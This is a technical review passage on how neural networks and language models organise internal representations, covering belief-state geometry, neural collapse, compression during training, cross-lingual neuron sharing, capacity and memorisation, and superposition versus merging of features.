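For a language model, the outcome of a passage is a distribution over everything that could follow it. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) defines predictive states for this case. Histories w and w′ belong to the same predictive state if every finite sequence of further tokens has the same probability after w as after w′.

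Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a simple source that shows why matching probabilities for the next token alone are not enough. The source produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point might see either of these histories:

| History | Chance that the next token is 0 | Next token if a 0 follows |
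|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/2 | Certainly 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | Certainly 1 |

After 01, the random bit must come next, followed by a 0. After 10, the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. If another 0 arrives, the first 0 must have been the random bit, so the second starts a new cycle and a 1 must follow.

A recurrent network that gave 01 and 10 the same code would predict the next token just as well. But after one more 0, it would still have a single code for both histories. Because the two histories are equally common, its best prediction would be to give 0 and 1 equal probability, which adds one bit of loss to a prediction that should have been certain.

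A transformer can avoid this problem because attention lets later tokens use the codes in earlier layers. Only the readout uses the last layer's code, and only to predict the next token. The last layer can therefore merge histories with the same next token, as long as information about the tokens after that is available elsewhere.

Shai and colleagues found this arrangement in a small transformer. They trained it on a source that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal observer moves among 36 states of belief about where the source is in this cycle and what the next bits will be, and many of these states give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to recover the 36 states from the transformer's codes. This worked poorly on the last layer, or any other single layer, but well on all the layers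 combined.

The distances between the combined codes closely matched the distances between the ideal states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token. The last layer also kept states apart on another source, where different states nearly always give different next-token predictions.

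These sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer's layers have, so a language model would have to store its predictive states in compressed form.

### Collapse in language models

Neural collapse normally requires a small number of equally common classes, consistent labels, and training that continues well after the error reaches zero. Wu and Papyan explain that language modeling meets none of these conditions. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, some far more common than others, and large models usually see their training text only a few times.

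The same text can also continue in different ways. Wu and Papyan trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-generated children's stories. More than half the sequences start with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of these. The code for this phrase can't equal both the mean for the comma and the means for all the other tokens that sometimes follow. If each code collapsed to the mean for a single next token, the model couldn't give these probabilities.

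Wu and Papyan therefore looked for partial collapse. They trained models with between 3.4 million and 205 million weights, grouped the last-layer codes by the token that actually came next, and compared the spread within each group with the distances between groups. This normalised spread fell as they made the models larger, especially wider, and trained them for longer. Models with less spread also predicted new text better. Among 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data, the spread accounted for about 19% of the variation in the loss on new text, a relationship that was barely statistically significant.

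However, the measure also falls when the codes get longer. Wu and Papyan divided the spread by the fourth power of the distance between group means, instead of the usual square, to give more weight to groups that are easily confused. As a result, doubling the length of every code vector cuts the measure to a quarter, whereas it would have no effect with the square. The group means did get longer in wider models and with more training, so some of the measured collapse may come from longer codes.

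Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed an idealised language model in which each context can have any code, there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, and there is almost no penalty on size. The codes grow without limit, because giving zero probability to a token that never follows a context requires an infinitely low score. As the codes grow, their directions settle into ones that depend only on which tokens can follow each context.

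Suppose only "tea" or "coffee" can follow each of two contexts, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after one and 0.6 and 0.4 after the other. In the limit, the contexts' codes point in the same direction, and the distance between them becomes negligible compared with their length. The model still gives the right probabilities for each context because the readout weights have also grown and can turn a relatively tiny difference between the codes into different predictions. A ratio like NC1 could therefore approach zero even though the model still predicts different probabilities for the two contexts.

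A long passage rarely occurs twice in training data, so a model is usually trained on only one continuation of it, not the full distribution. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, asked how models can still learn that different contexts have similar continuations. If each context has a single label, neural collapse should eventually remove everything except the label from the last layer.

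Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on 800 inputs, each made of a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Under the training objective, "red circle" is no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star". Even so, early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar codes. This was clear after 30 passes through the data, and it held among inputs with different labels.

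After 10,000 passes, much of this similarity had gone. The codes had moved towards the pattern that neural collapse predicts, in which inputs with the same label are close together and inputs with different labels are about equally far apart. The codes moved further towards this pattern in the larger models. The change was generally strongest near the readout, while earlier layers could still show which inputs shared a colour or shape.

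Similar inputs affect the weights in similar ways, so gradient descent can put similar classes near each other for a while, even when labels are certain and the information bottleneck gives no reason to. Large language models stop training after a few passes through their data, so they may never reach the stage at which this structure disappears. Zhao and colleagues tested only small artificial languages, so this is still a conjecture for large language models.

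### Learning is Forgetting

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for fitting and compression in full-sized language models. They studied OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. To estimate how much the codes reveal about the input, they used the following method:

1. Rescale every code to a length of 1.
2. Scatter reference points at random over the sphere on which the codes now lie, and divide each code among them, with nearer points getting larger shares.
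3. Average these shares over all the codes in a layer, and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Calculate the entropy again for the codes of each input token separately, and subtract the average of these from the overall entropy.

If the codes for the token "bank" all lie near one reference point and other tokens' codes lie elsewhere, the token can be identified from its code and the estimate is high. If every token's codes are spread over the sphere in the same way, the estimate is zero. Conklin and colleagues averaged the estimates over all layers. They used the same method to estimate the information about the following text, but grouped codes by what comes next instead of by token.

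Most long contexts occur only once, so the method can't group codes by their full context. Conklin and colleagues instead grouped them by the current token alone or by the last two, three or four tokens. They used the same 10,000 samples of web text for every model. They claim that their estimate allows fair comparisons between models, but not that it measures the true entropy of the codes.

In the model with 7 billion weights, information about the following token rose first. A long second phase began around when the model's loss started to level off. In this phase, information about the current token fell, while information about the following token stayed roughly the same. When Conklin and colleagues grouped codes by three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell in the second phase. They suggest this happened because longer stretches of text before and after a given point are so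 alike that a model can't easily compress one without the other.

Because the method rescales the codes, growing weights can't produce these phases the way they did with fixed bins. But it also ignores differences in the codes' lengths, which were all that still distinguished inputs of the same class in Min and colleagues' network.

Information about the current token can fall because the model separates different uses of that token, not only because it merges tokens. Suppose the codes for "bank" start close together. Later in training, they move towards "shore" in passages about rivers and towards "lender" in passages about money. The codes now carry less information about which token the model has just read, partly because "bank" and "shore" have become more similar and partly because the two uses of "bank" have moved apart. The estimate combines both effects. Conklin and colleagues did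 find that in the larger models, more of the information is about context and less is about single tokens.

They describe the trained models as close to optimal compression, meaning that nearly all the information the models hold about the input is also information about what follows. They judge this against a line on which the two amounts are equal. As they note, the true information bottleneck limit can require more information about the input than this line does, so a model's distance from the line isn't exactly its distance from the best possible code. Across 47 models from several developers, those with more information about the next token per unit of information about the current one tended to score higher on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

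The 32-billion-weight model went through the same two phases as the 7-billion-weight one, but the 1-billion-weight model completed only the first. It fluctuated for much of its training and slowly moved away from the line. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of weights before it can compress data of a given complexity well. If models compressed their inputs only because they lacked capacity, the smallest one should have compressed the most.

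## Does less capacity lead to more sharing?

The smallest OLMo2 model compressed its inputs least, but comparing the OLMo2 models wasn't a controlled test of capacity. Multilingual language models are a natural choice for such a test, since a model that processes English and Spanish could handle "house" and "casa" with separate hidden units or the same ones.

The two words aren't quite co-predicting inputs, because English text usually follows one and Spanish text the other. Giving them the same code would lose information about which language each word is in, which the model needs to choose the next word. But the codes can have the same component for the meaning and different components for the language. In this case, limited capacity would encourage sharing the meaning component rather than merging the codes.

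### One text in two languages

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, varied the capacity of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They copied an easy-to-read English New Testament, replacing each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary with a new one. This "Fake-English" has the same grammar as English but no words in common with it. They trained two sizes of the model on both versions. The large model's layers were 12 times as wide as the small one's, which should have given it room to treat the languages separately.

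Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often the code for a word or sentence is closer to the code for its translation than to the code for any alternative.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Three changes that separate the languages | 0.12 | 0.00 |

BERT adds a vector to each word to mark its position in the text, and normally both languages use the same position vectors. When each language had its own position vectors, the large model separated the languages almost completely, while the small model still matched some words and sentences across them.

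The standard design gives a less clear result. The large model was worse at matching words but at least as good at matching sentences. Dufter and Schütze also trained the large model with a learning rate 20 times lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. The large model fitted its training text much more closely, so it may have relied more on memorisation.

Changes to the data had effects at least as large. Reversing the word order of every Fake-English sentence cut the small model's score from 0.70 to 0.01, and training on a different half of the text in each language instead cut it to 0.25. The model was equally small in all these experiments, so limited capacity isn't enough to make two languages share codes.

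### Neurons for the same concept

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied sharing in full-sized models. They didn't vary capacity. Instead, they followed models through training and inferred that limited capacity was behind the changes they saw. Most of their results come from BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million weights and 24 layers. They looked for neurons, meaning individual hidden units, that respond to a concept:

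1. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they collected sentences that contain the concept and 1,000 that don't, and translated them all into the other languages.
2. They recorded each neuron's highest activity in each sentence.
3. They ranked the sentences by this activity and calculated the neuron's average precision, which is high if the sentences containing the concept come first.
4. They kept the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept in each language and counted how many any two languages had in common.

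The overlap grew during training until an average pair of languages shared about one-sixth of their 500 neurons. Two random sets of 500 would share less than 1%. The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17. The first layers also had many concept neurons, but fewer were shared by several languages, probably because they responded to particular words or parts of words.

Riemenschneider and Frank then took the 500 neurons identified from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, artificially set each to its typical activity for those sentences, and let the model write with no other prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model mostly wrote in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes but mostly in English. By then, the neurons seemed to represent the concept but not the language, so the model defaulted to the most common language in its training data. Activating neurons identified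 from Swahili text didn't produce a notable amount of Swahili at any stage.

These results show that languages came to share neurons, but they don't show that limited capacity was the cause, because the model stayed the same size while sharing increased. A version with 7.1 billion weights showed the same trends, but comparing the two models doesn't test the explanation either, because both were short of capacity. At about 3.6 bits per weight, even the 7.1-billion-weight model could store only about 3 gigabytes, far less than its training text.

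Models can also develop similar codes for different languages when those languages don't compete for capacity. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained a separate model on each language. The models' codes could be aligned, and two of the models used overlapping circuits, or groups of components, for the same grammatical task. This similarity must come from what the languages and training methods have in common. It doesn't explain why a single model uses the same neurons for two languages instead of similar but separate ones.

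Sharing also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares models whose vocabularies gave a language either too few tokens or a fair share. With a fair share, German, French and Arabic each had more overlap with the partner language in the neurons for particular facts, while Chinese changed much less. The difference generally remained when the models compared knew about the same number of facts. The study subtracts the overlap expected between neurons for different facts, so neurons that respond to almost everything don't inflate the result.

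It is less clear whether related languages share more neurons. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* reports that the overlap between neurons for syntax depends on how closely related the languages are. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites a finding that similar languages may not share many neurons in models such as BLOOM.

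### When tasks compete for hidden units

Two tasks that have little in common can't solve a shortage of room by sharing. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, varied capacity and measured how much one task interfered with another. In their simplest experiment, the input is four bits and there are four tasks:

- Left copy: report the first bit.
- Left XOR: report whether the first two bits differ.
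- Right copy: report the third bit.
- Right XOR: report whether the last two bits differ.

They trained a separate network on each of the four combinations of a left task and a right task. Each network had one hidden layer, which both of its tasks used. For each network, they calculated a correlation E, the proportion of inputs on which it got both tasks right or both wrong, minus the proportion on which it got only one right. Their score is

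S = E(copy, copy) + E(copy, XOR) + E(XOR, copy) − E(XOR, XOR)

The formula comes from Bell's theorem in physics, though nothing in these networks is quantum. Suppose that the network's answers on each task don't depend on the other task it learned. For a given input, let l₁ and l₂ be the results on the left copy and left XOR tasks, and r₁ and r₂ the results on the right ones, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The input then contributes

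l₁(r₁ + r₂) + l₂(r₁ − r₂)

One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2, and its average over all inputs lies between those values. If S is above 2, the answers on at least one task must have depended on its partner. The test needs four networks because a single network that learned all four tasks would have only one set of answers, so its S could never exceed 2.

| Hidden units | E(copy, copy) | E(copy, XOR) | E(XOR, copy) | E(XOR, XOR) | S |
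|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.04 |
| 7 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With three hidden units, accuracy on an XOR task was about 95% when the network was also trained on a copying task, but 87% when it was also trained on the other XOR. An XOR needs two rectified linear units and copying a bit needs one, so three units are enough for one of each, but the simplest solution for two XORs takes four.

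The two tasks' gradients, the directions in which training on each task would change the shared weights, also conflicted. With three units, their average cosine was −0.81, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. It stayed negative even in wider networks that learned both tasks perfectly, so conflicting gradients don't by themselves show that a network is too small.

Wu and colleagues found a larger effect in networks that read images of two handwritten digits. A network with four convolutional layers and 32 channels identified the left digit 99% of the time when its other task was only to detect a 1 on the right. When it also had to identify the right digit, its accuracy on the left digit fell to 62%. With 64 channels, that accuracy was 98%. Every network trained for 50 passes through the data, so the narrower one might have improved with more training.

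The score is an imperfect measure of sharing because it is 2 whenever the networks perform every task perfectly, whether or not the tasks share any hidden directions. It can also be below 2 because the networks have learned very little.

### Redundant and unrelated tasks

The bilingual and XOR experiments differ in how much their tasks have in common, which matters when capacity is limited. Suppose a linear network has one hidden unit, and one task labels A and B as +1 and C and D as −1. If a second task has the same labels, the unit can fit both tasks exactly. If the second task instead labels A and C as +1 and B and D as −1, the unit can fit one task or divide its capacity between them, but the squared errors add up to at least 4 either way.

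With a second unit, the unrelated tasks no longer compete. The redundant tasks no longer have to share, although they still do in the smallest-weight fit. Limited capacity therefore pushes redundant tasks to share and makes unrelated tasks compete. The capacity-redundancy inequality expresses the same condition in bits.

Redundancy also has to take a form the network can use. Fake-English with reversed sentences contains the same information as ordinary Fake-English, but the small BERT model didn't align the reversed version with English, perhaps because it couldn't use the same position vectors and attention patterns for both word orders.

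Wu and colleagues also compared related and unrelated tasks in BERT, using low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adds a trainable correction BA, where the matrix A reduces the layer's activity to r numbers and B expands it. The rank r therefore works like the width of a hidden layer. For the unrelated tasks (sentiment, paraphrase, common sense and mathematics), S peaked at 2.22 at rank 2 and was back to about 2 at rank 16. For the related tasks (paraphrase in four languages), it rose from 1.47 at rank 1 to 1.99 at rank 64 and never exceeded 2.

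One would expect this if related tasks shared the adapter, but it is weak evidence that they did. The four paraphrase tasks were about equally difficult, so their correlations were similar. If all four equal c, S is 2c, which can't exceed 2 however much the tasks interfere.

### Shared and separate adapters

Khan tested whether related tasks should share capacity by using adapters to detect 12 emotions, such as joy and anger, in short texts. Either all the emotions shared one adapter or each of six groups had its own, with the same total rank in both cases. Khan grouped emotions whose gradients pointed in similar directions. The results below are the average chance that the model ranks a text with the emotion above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

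| Total rank | One shared adapter | Six grouped adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.744 | Not possible |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Grouping helped much less on GLUE, a set of eight varied language tasks. At a total rank of 8, the average score was 0.712 with one shared adapter, 0.723 with grouped adapters and 0.720 with a separate adapter for each task. At rank 64, separate adapters did best, averaging 0.730 compared with 0.715 for the shared adapter.

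Khan attributes the shared adapter's poor results to competition for limited capacity, but the emotion experiments fit that explanation badly. Raising the shared adapter's rank from 4 to 32 didn't improve it. Random groups also did almost as well as groups of similar emotions, scoring 0.800 against 0.821 at rank 8 and 0.824 against 0.827 at rank 12. If grouping helped by letting related tasks share, random groups should have done much worse.

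The training method made a larger difference. In a separate set of runs, one shared adapter of rank 4 scored 0.725 with ordinary training and 0.903 with a method that removes the conflicting parts of the tasks' gradients. Rank 4 was therefore enough for all 12 emotions, but ordinary training did not use it well.

Khan also derives that grouping should help only if it removes more interference than it loses in redundancy between groups. But if capacity means bits, one shared code can hold all the groups' codes side by side within the same total budget. The best shared code therefore keeps at least as much predictive information as the best separate codes. If grouping keeps more, training must not have found the best shared code.

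### When a model runs out of memory

A model's weights can also run out of capacity. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a million weights can store 3.6 million bits. A random sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits, so the model could memorise about 5,100 such sequences. Morris and colleagues found that the total a model memorises stops rising at a limit like this, even when it is trained on more random data.

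They then used real text, which has patterns that a model can learn, and varied the size of both the model and the dataset. To separate memorising from learning patterns, they counted how many fewer bits it takes to encode a passage with the trained model than with a reference model trained on much more text. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about that passage.

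With small datasets, the models mostly memorised. Predictions for new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The turning point depended on the size of the dataset relative to the model, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages. They offer this only as one theory and didn't examine the models' hidden-layer codes.

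*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found that networks can begin to generalise well before they run out of capacity. Song and Ye trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime. For the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 problems, and memorising their answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. These networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so about 55,000 weights would be enough to memorise the set. Networks with somewhat more capacity than this still learned the general rule without memorising the answers first. Only larger networks consistently grokked, meaning that they memorised first and generalised later.

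Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each network took to learn division and how long it took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Across ten primes, the network size at which memorising became faster than learning division closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% larger. It predicted the start of grokking better than capacity alone.

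Capacity still matters in this account because it affects speed. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorise the data was roughly

12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Data that would fill a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, while data that would fill half takes about 3,100. A network with plenty of room left can therefore find the general rule first simply because memorising is slow.

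The effect of capacity is hard to separate from the effect of training time. If researchers train a small and a large network for the same number of steps, the large one may have memorised its data but not yet learned the rule. In Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network, every training sequence had its own state before any states merged, and languages in BLOOM came to share neurons only as training continued. A larger model that shares less at one point in training may therefore share more later.

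The amount of data also affects whether a network memorises first. In Song and Ye's experiments, a larger prime meant more problems to memorise, and the range of network sizes that consistently memorised first narrowed. For the primes 197 and 199, no size they tried memorised first in all ten runs.

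## How does merging differ from superposition?

Superposition and merging can both leave features with overlapping directions, so the directions alone may not show which has occurred. A decoder is any function that takes a code and estimates which features produced it. Features have merged if no decoder can determine which one was present; otherwise, they only share dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Features are in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and a decoder can still reproduce nearly all the variation in each feature. They measure this for each feature by

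R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average.

The result depends on which decoders the test allows. According to Shi and colleagues, if up to k features can be active at once, a linear decoder that must handle every combination needs a layer width that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the combination with the fewest active features can work with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. The features may therefore still be recoverable when a linear decoder fails.

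### The toy model

The current idea of superposition comes largely from two papers of 2022, although it has older roots in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and restore it:

1. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features are sparse if S is close to 1.
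2. The network computes a code h = Wx with fewer numbers than there are features. Column i of W is the direction of feature i.
3. The readout reuses the same weights: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU stands for rectified linear units and b is a list of constants.
4. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the earlier example, two features share one dimension. The first has direction 1, the second has direction −1, and there are no constants. If only the first is active, at 0.7, the code is 0.7. The readout multiplies this by 1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative result to zero, so the output is (0.7, 0), which matches the input exactly. If only the second is active, at 0.4, the code is −0.4 and the output is (0, 0.4), which is also exact.

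The readout fails when both features are active. If the first is at 0.7 and the second is at 0.4, the code is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0) instead of (0.7, 0.4).

Now compare this with a network that gives both features the same direction, about 0.71:

| Active features | Code, opposite directions | Output | Code, same direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.7, 0) | 0.49 | (0.35, 0.35) |
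| Second at 0.7 | −0.7 | (0, 0.7) | 0.49 | (0.35, 0.35) |
| Both at 0.7 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.99 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Both arrangements merge some inputs. Opposite directions give "both at 0.7" the same code as "neither", while a shared direction gives "first only" the same code as "second only". Superposition works when the inputs it merges are rare.

When two independent features have opposite directions, R² is 0.995 if each is active 1% of the time, 0.95 at 10% and 0.60 at 50%. For equally important features, this arrangement has a lower error than giving the whole dimension to one of them, as long as each is active less than about 57% of the time. When the features share a direction, R² stays near 0.5 for rare features whatever the decoder, because the code shows that one of them is present but not which one.

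When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it stored only the two most important ones if the features were dense. When the features were sparse and equally important, it stored all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. A linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

In the pentagon, if the directions have length 1, a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 to the output for each of its two neighbours. Setting the constants b to −0.31 removes these false signals, but it also lowers the true one from 1 to 0.69. Trained networks compensate with slightly larger weights.

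### How much of a dimension a feature receives

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a feature receives as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum includes every feature, i among them. Capacity here means a fraction of a dimension. It is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others and 0 for one that the layer ignores. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the layer's width. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

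This capacity measures sharing, and it doesn't show whether features have merged. The table gives its value for two rare, independent features in one dimension, along with the R² that the best decoder can reach:

| Directions | Capacity | Best R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 each | Nearly 1 each |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.5 each | About 0.5 each |

The capacity formula squares every overlap, so its value is the same whether two features point in the same direction or in opposite directions. A nonlinear decoder can use the sign of the overlap, which squaring removes.

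Scherlis and colleagues use the definition to explain which features share dimensions. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity reduces the error by more than this amount at every level up to 1, and gets nothing if extra capacity always reduces it by less. If each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the error by more than the last, no features share, because it is always better to give one feature a whole dimension before giving any capacity to another.

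How features share dimensions has an exact solution for a network whose units square their inputs. Sharing depends on the features' kurtosis, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for sparse features. For example, with a kurtosis of 13, two dimensions and four features of importance 3, 1, 1 and 0.2, the solution gives the features capacities, in dimensions, of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

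### When interference helps

In both of these accounts, overlap between features is a cost. The output for one feature picks up part of the others, and the network has to filter this out. In March 2026, Prieto and colleagues argued that this is only part of the picture, because it assumes that features are mostly unrelated. They write the reconstruction of feature i, which has the value fᵢ, as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

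The first term is the signal, which comes from the feature itself. The second is interference from all the other active features. (This is interference while the network runs, not while it learns.)

Suppose two features are always either both 1 or both 0, and each has the direction 0.71 in a one-dimensional layer. When they are active, each receives a signal of 0.5, and interference from the other adds the 0.5 needed to reach the correct value of 1. When they are inactive, both the signal and the interference are zero.

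The same happens with any number of features if their values vary in no more independent directions than the layer has dimensions. A linear network can then project the features onto those directions without error. When the features are measured from their averages, the interference on feature i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, so it always has the same sign as the signal.

Projection also requires much smaller weights. A network can recover a feature mainly from its own signal only if ‖wᵢ‖² is about 1, so the squared weights for d features add up to about d. A projection onto m dimensions multiplies m perpendicular directions by 1 and all others by 0, so its squared weights add up to exactly m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 without projection and 200 with it. Weight decay therefore favours projection, especially in narrow layers.

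Real features never fit perfectly into a few dimensions, so projection leaves an error that the network must balance against the size of its weights. The network can also combine the two methods. Suppose a word's own signal is 0.5, related words add another 0.5, and the constant is −0.4. The output is 0.6 when the word appears among related words, but only 0.1 when either appears without the other.

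Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlated features tend to interfere positively rather than negatively. Prieto and colleagues add an explanation of why this can reduce both the error and the weights, and evidence that it happens with real text.

### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

In their experiment on Wikipedia text, Prieto and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave 1,621,198 training samples. Their networks had the same design as the 2022 toy model.

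At a width of 200, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clear clusters, such as sports, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800, but adding weight decay at that width restored them. Both results fit the argument about weights. They come from two-dimensional maps of the directions, which can exaggerate or hide clusters, but the networks' only information about meaning was which words appeared together.

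The directions for the 12 months of the year formed a circle when projected onto the two dimensions in which they varied most. This reflected how often the months appear together. January, for example, appears with December and February more often than with August. The months had not merged, since a linear decoder recovered them from the full layer with an R² of 0.98, even though no two months had perpendicular directions.

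In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features correlated in the same circular way, the arrangement changed with the network's width. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out interference. With 12, the circle disappeared and every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

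A word can have a sensible position even when the network can barely identify it. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on new text but close to zero when each appeared alone. In 81% of the samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters. In the network with 200 dimensions, the science words divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could only partly reconstruct many of them.

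In one network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words that a linear decoder could recover, using 0.5 as the threshold, and 4,073 that needed a nonlinear decoder. Apparently, neither decoder could recover the remaining 5,405 words. Some of these may have merged with related words, but a better decoder might still separate them.

### When a correlated pair becomes one point

The two features that are always equal also show a limit of the R² test. A decoder recovers both perfectly, so the test counts them as in superposition, but only because the data never contains one without the other. If one later appeared alone, no decoder could identify it. A test can show whether a layer has merged two features only if it includes inputs on which they differ.

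Elhage and colleagues studied correlated pairs that do differ. The two features in a pair, a and b, were always active together, but their values were independent. If the layer has only one dimension for the pair, the best linear code is

(a + b)/√2

and the difference between a and b is lost. For instance, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 produce the same code as a = 0.3 and b = 0.9. The average squared error, whenever the pair is active, is 1/12 with this code and 1/3 with opposite directions. For a pair that is never active together, opposite directions have no error at all and a shared direction has an error of 1/6.

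With three such pairs in two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon when the features were rarely active, with the members of each pair side by side but distinct. As the features became more common, the members of each pair moved closer together until they shared a single direction. The width stayed the same, but more features had to be represented at once. When there were enough dimensions, the network tended to use perpendicular directions even for correlated features.

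Two words can also merge without ever appearing together. Suppose a network has to restore three equally common sets of words: "sofa" with "cushion", "couch" with "cushion", and "goal" with "ball". The best linear network with one hidden unit separates the sports words from the furniture words and gives both furniture sets the same code. For either furniture set, it outputs 1 for "cushion" and 0.5 each for "sofa" and "couch". A second hidden unit is enough to separate all three sets.

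### Co-occurrence and shared outcomes

"Sofa" and "couch" merge here because both appear with "cushion", which the network has to restore in either case. "Cushion" therefore acts somewhat like a shared outcome. But co-occurrence and shared outcomes can have opposite effects on the same pair of inputs.

In the four-input example, A and B never appear together. Opposite directions therefore suit a network that only has to reconstruct its inputs, because A and B can then share a dimension without interfering. A network that only has to predict the outcome, and that starts from small weights, learns nearly the same code for A and B. The inputs are identical in both cases, so the difference must come from what the network has to produce.

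Prieto and colleagues showed that shared outcomes can organize a network's codes without co-occurrence. They trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west, for pairs drawn from the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities tended to occur together, but the network still learned a map. A linear decoder fitted to the codes of some cities predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98.

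Nearby cities get the same answer when paired with almost any distant city, so they are nearly co-predicting. Their codes were close but remained distinct, because the network sometimes has to give the direction from one to the other. The network also relied on the coordinates. Keeping only the part of each code that represented the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%.

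Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a pattern among features matches how often they occur together. It does for the circle of months but not for the map of cities. This check is less useful for language models, because so many pairs of words both occur together and predict the same outcome.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

Researchers who study language models usually don't know in advance which features a layer contains. To find them, many train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the layer's activity from a large set of units called latents. Only a few latents may be active at once, and ideally each corresponds to one feature.

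A sparse autoencoder receives only the layer's activity, so two inputs with exactly the same code must activate the same latents, and training cannot restore the distinction. In the one-dimensional toy model, a sparse autoencoder could separate two features with opposite directions by using one latent for positive codes and another for negative ones. If the features share a direction, its latents can only indicate that one or the other is present.

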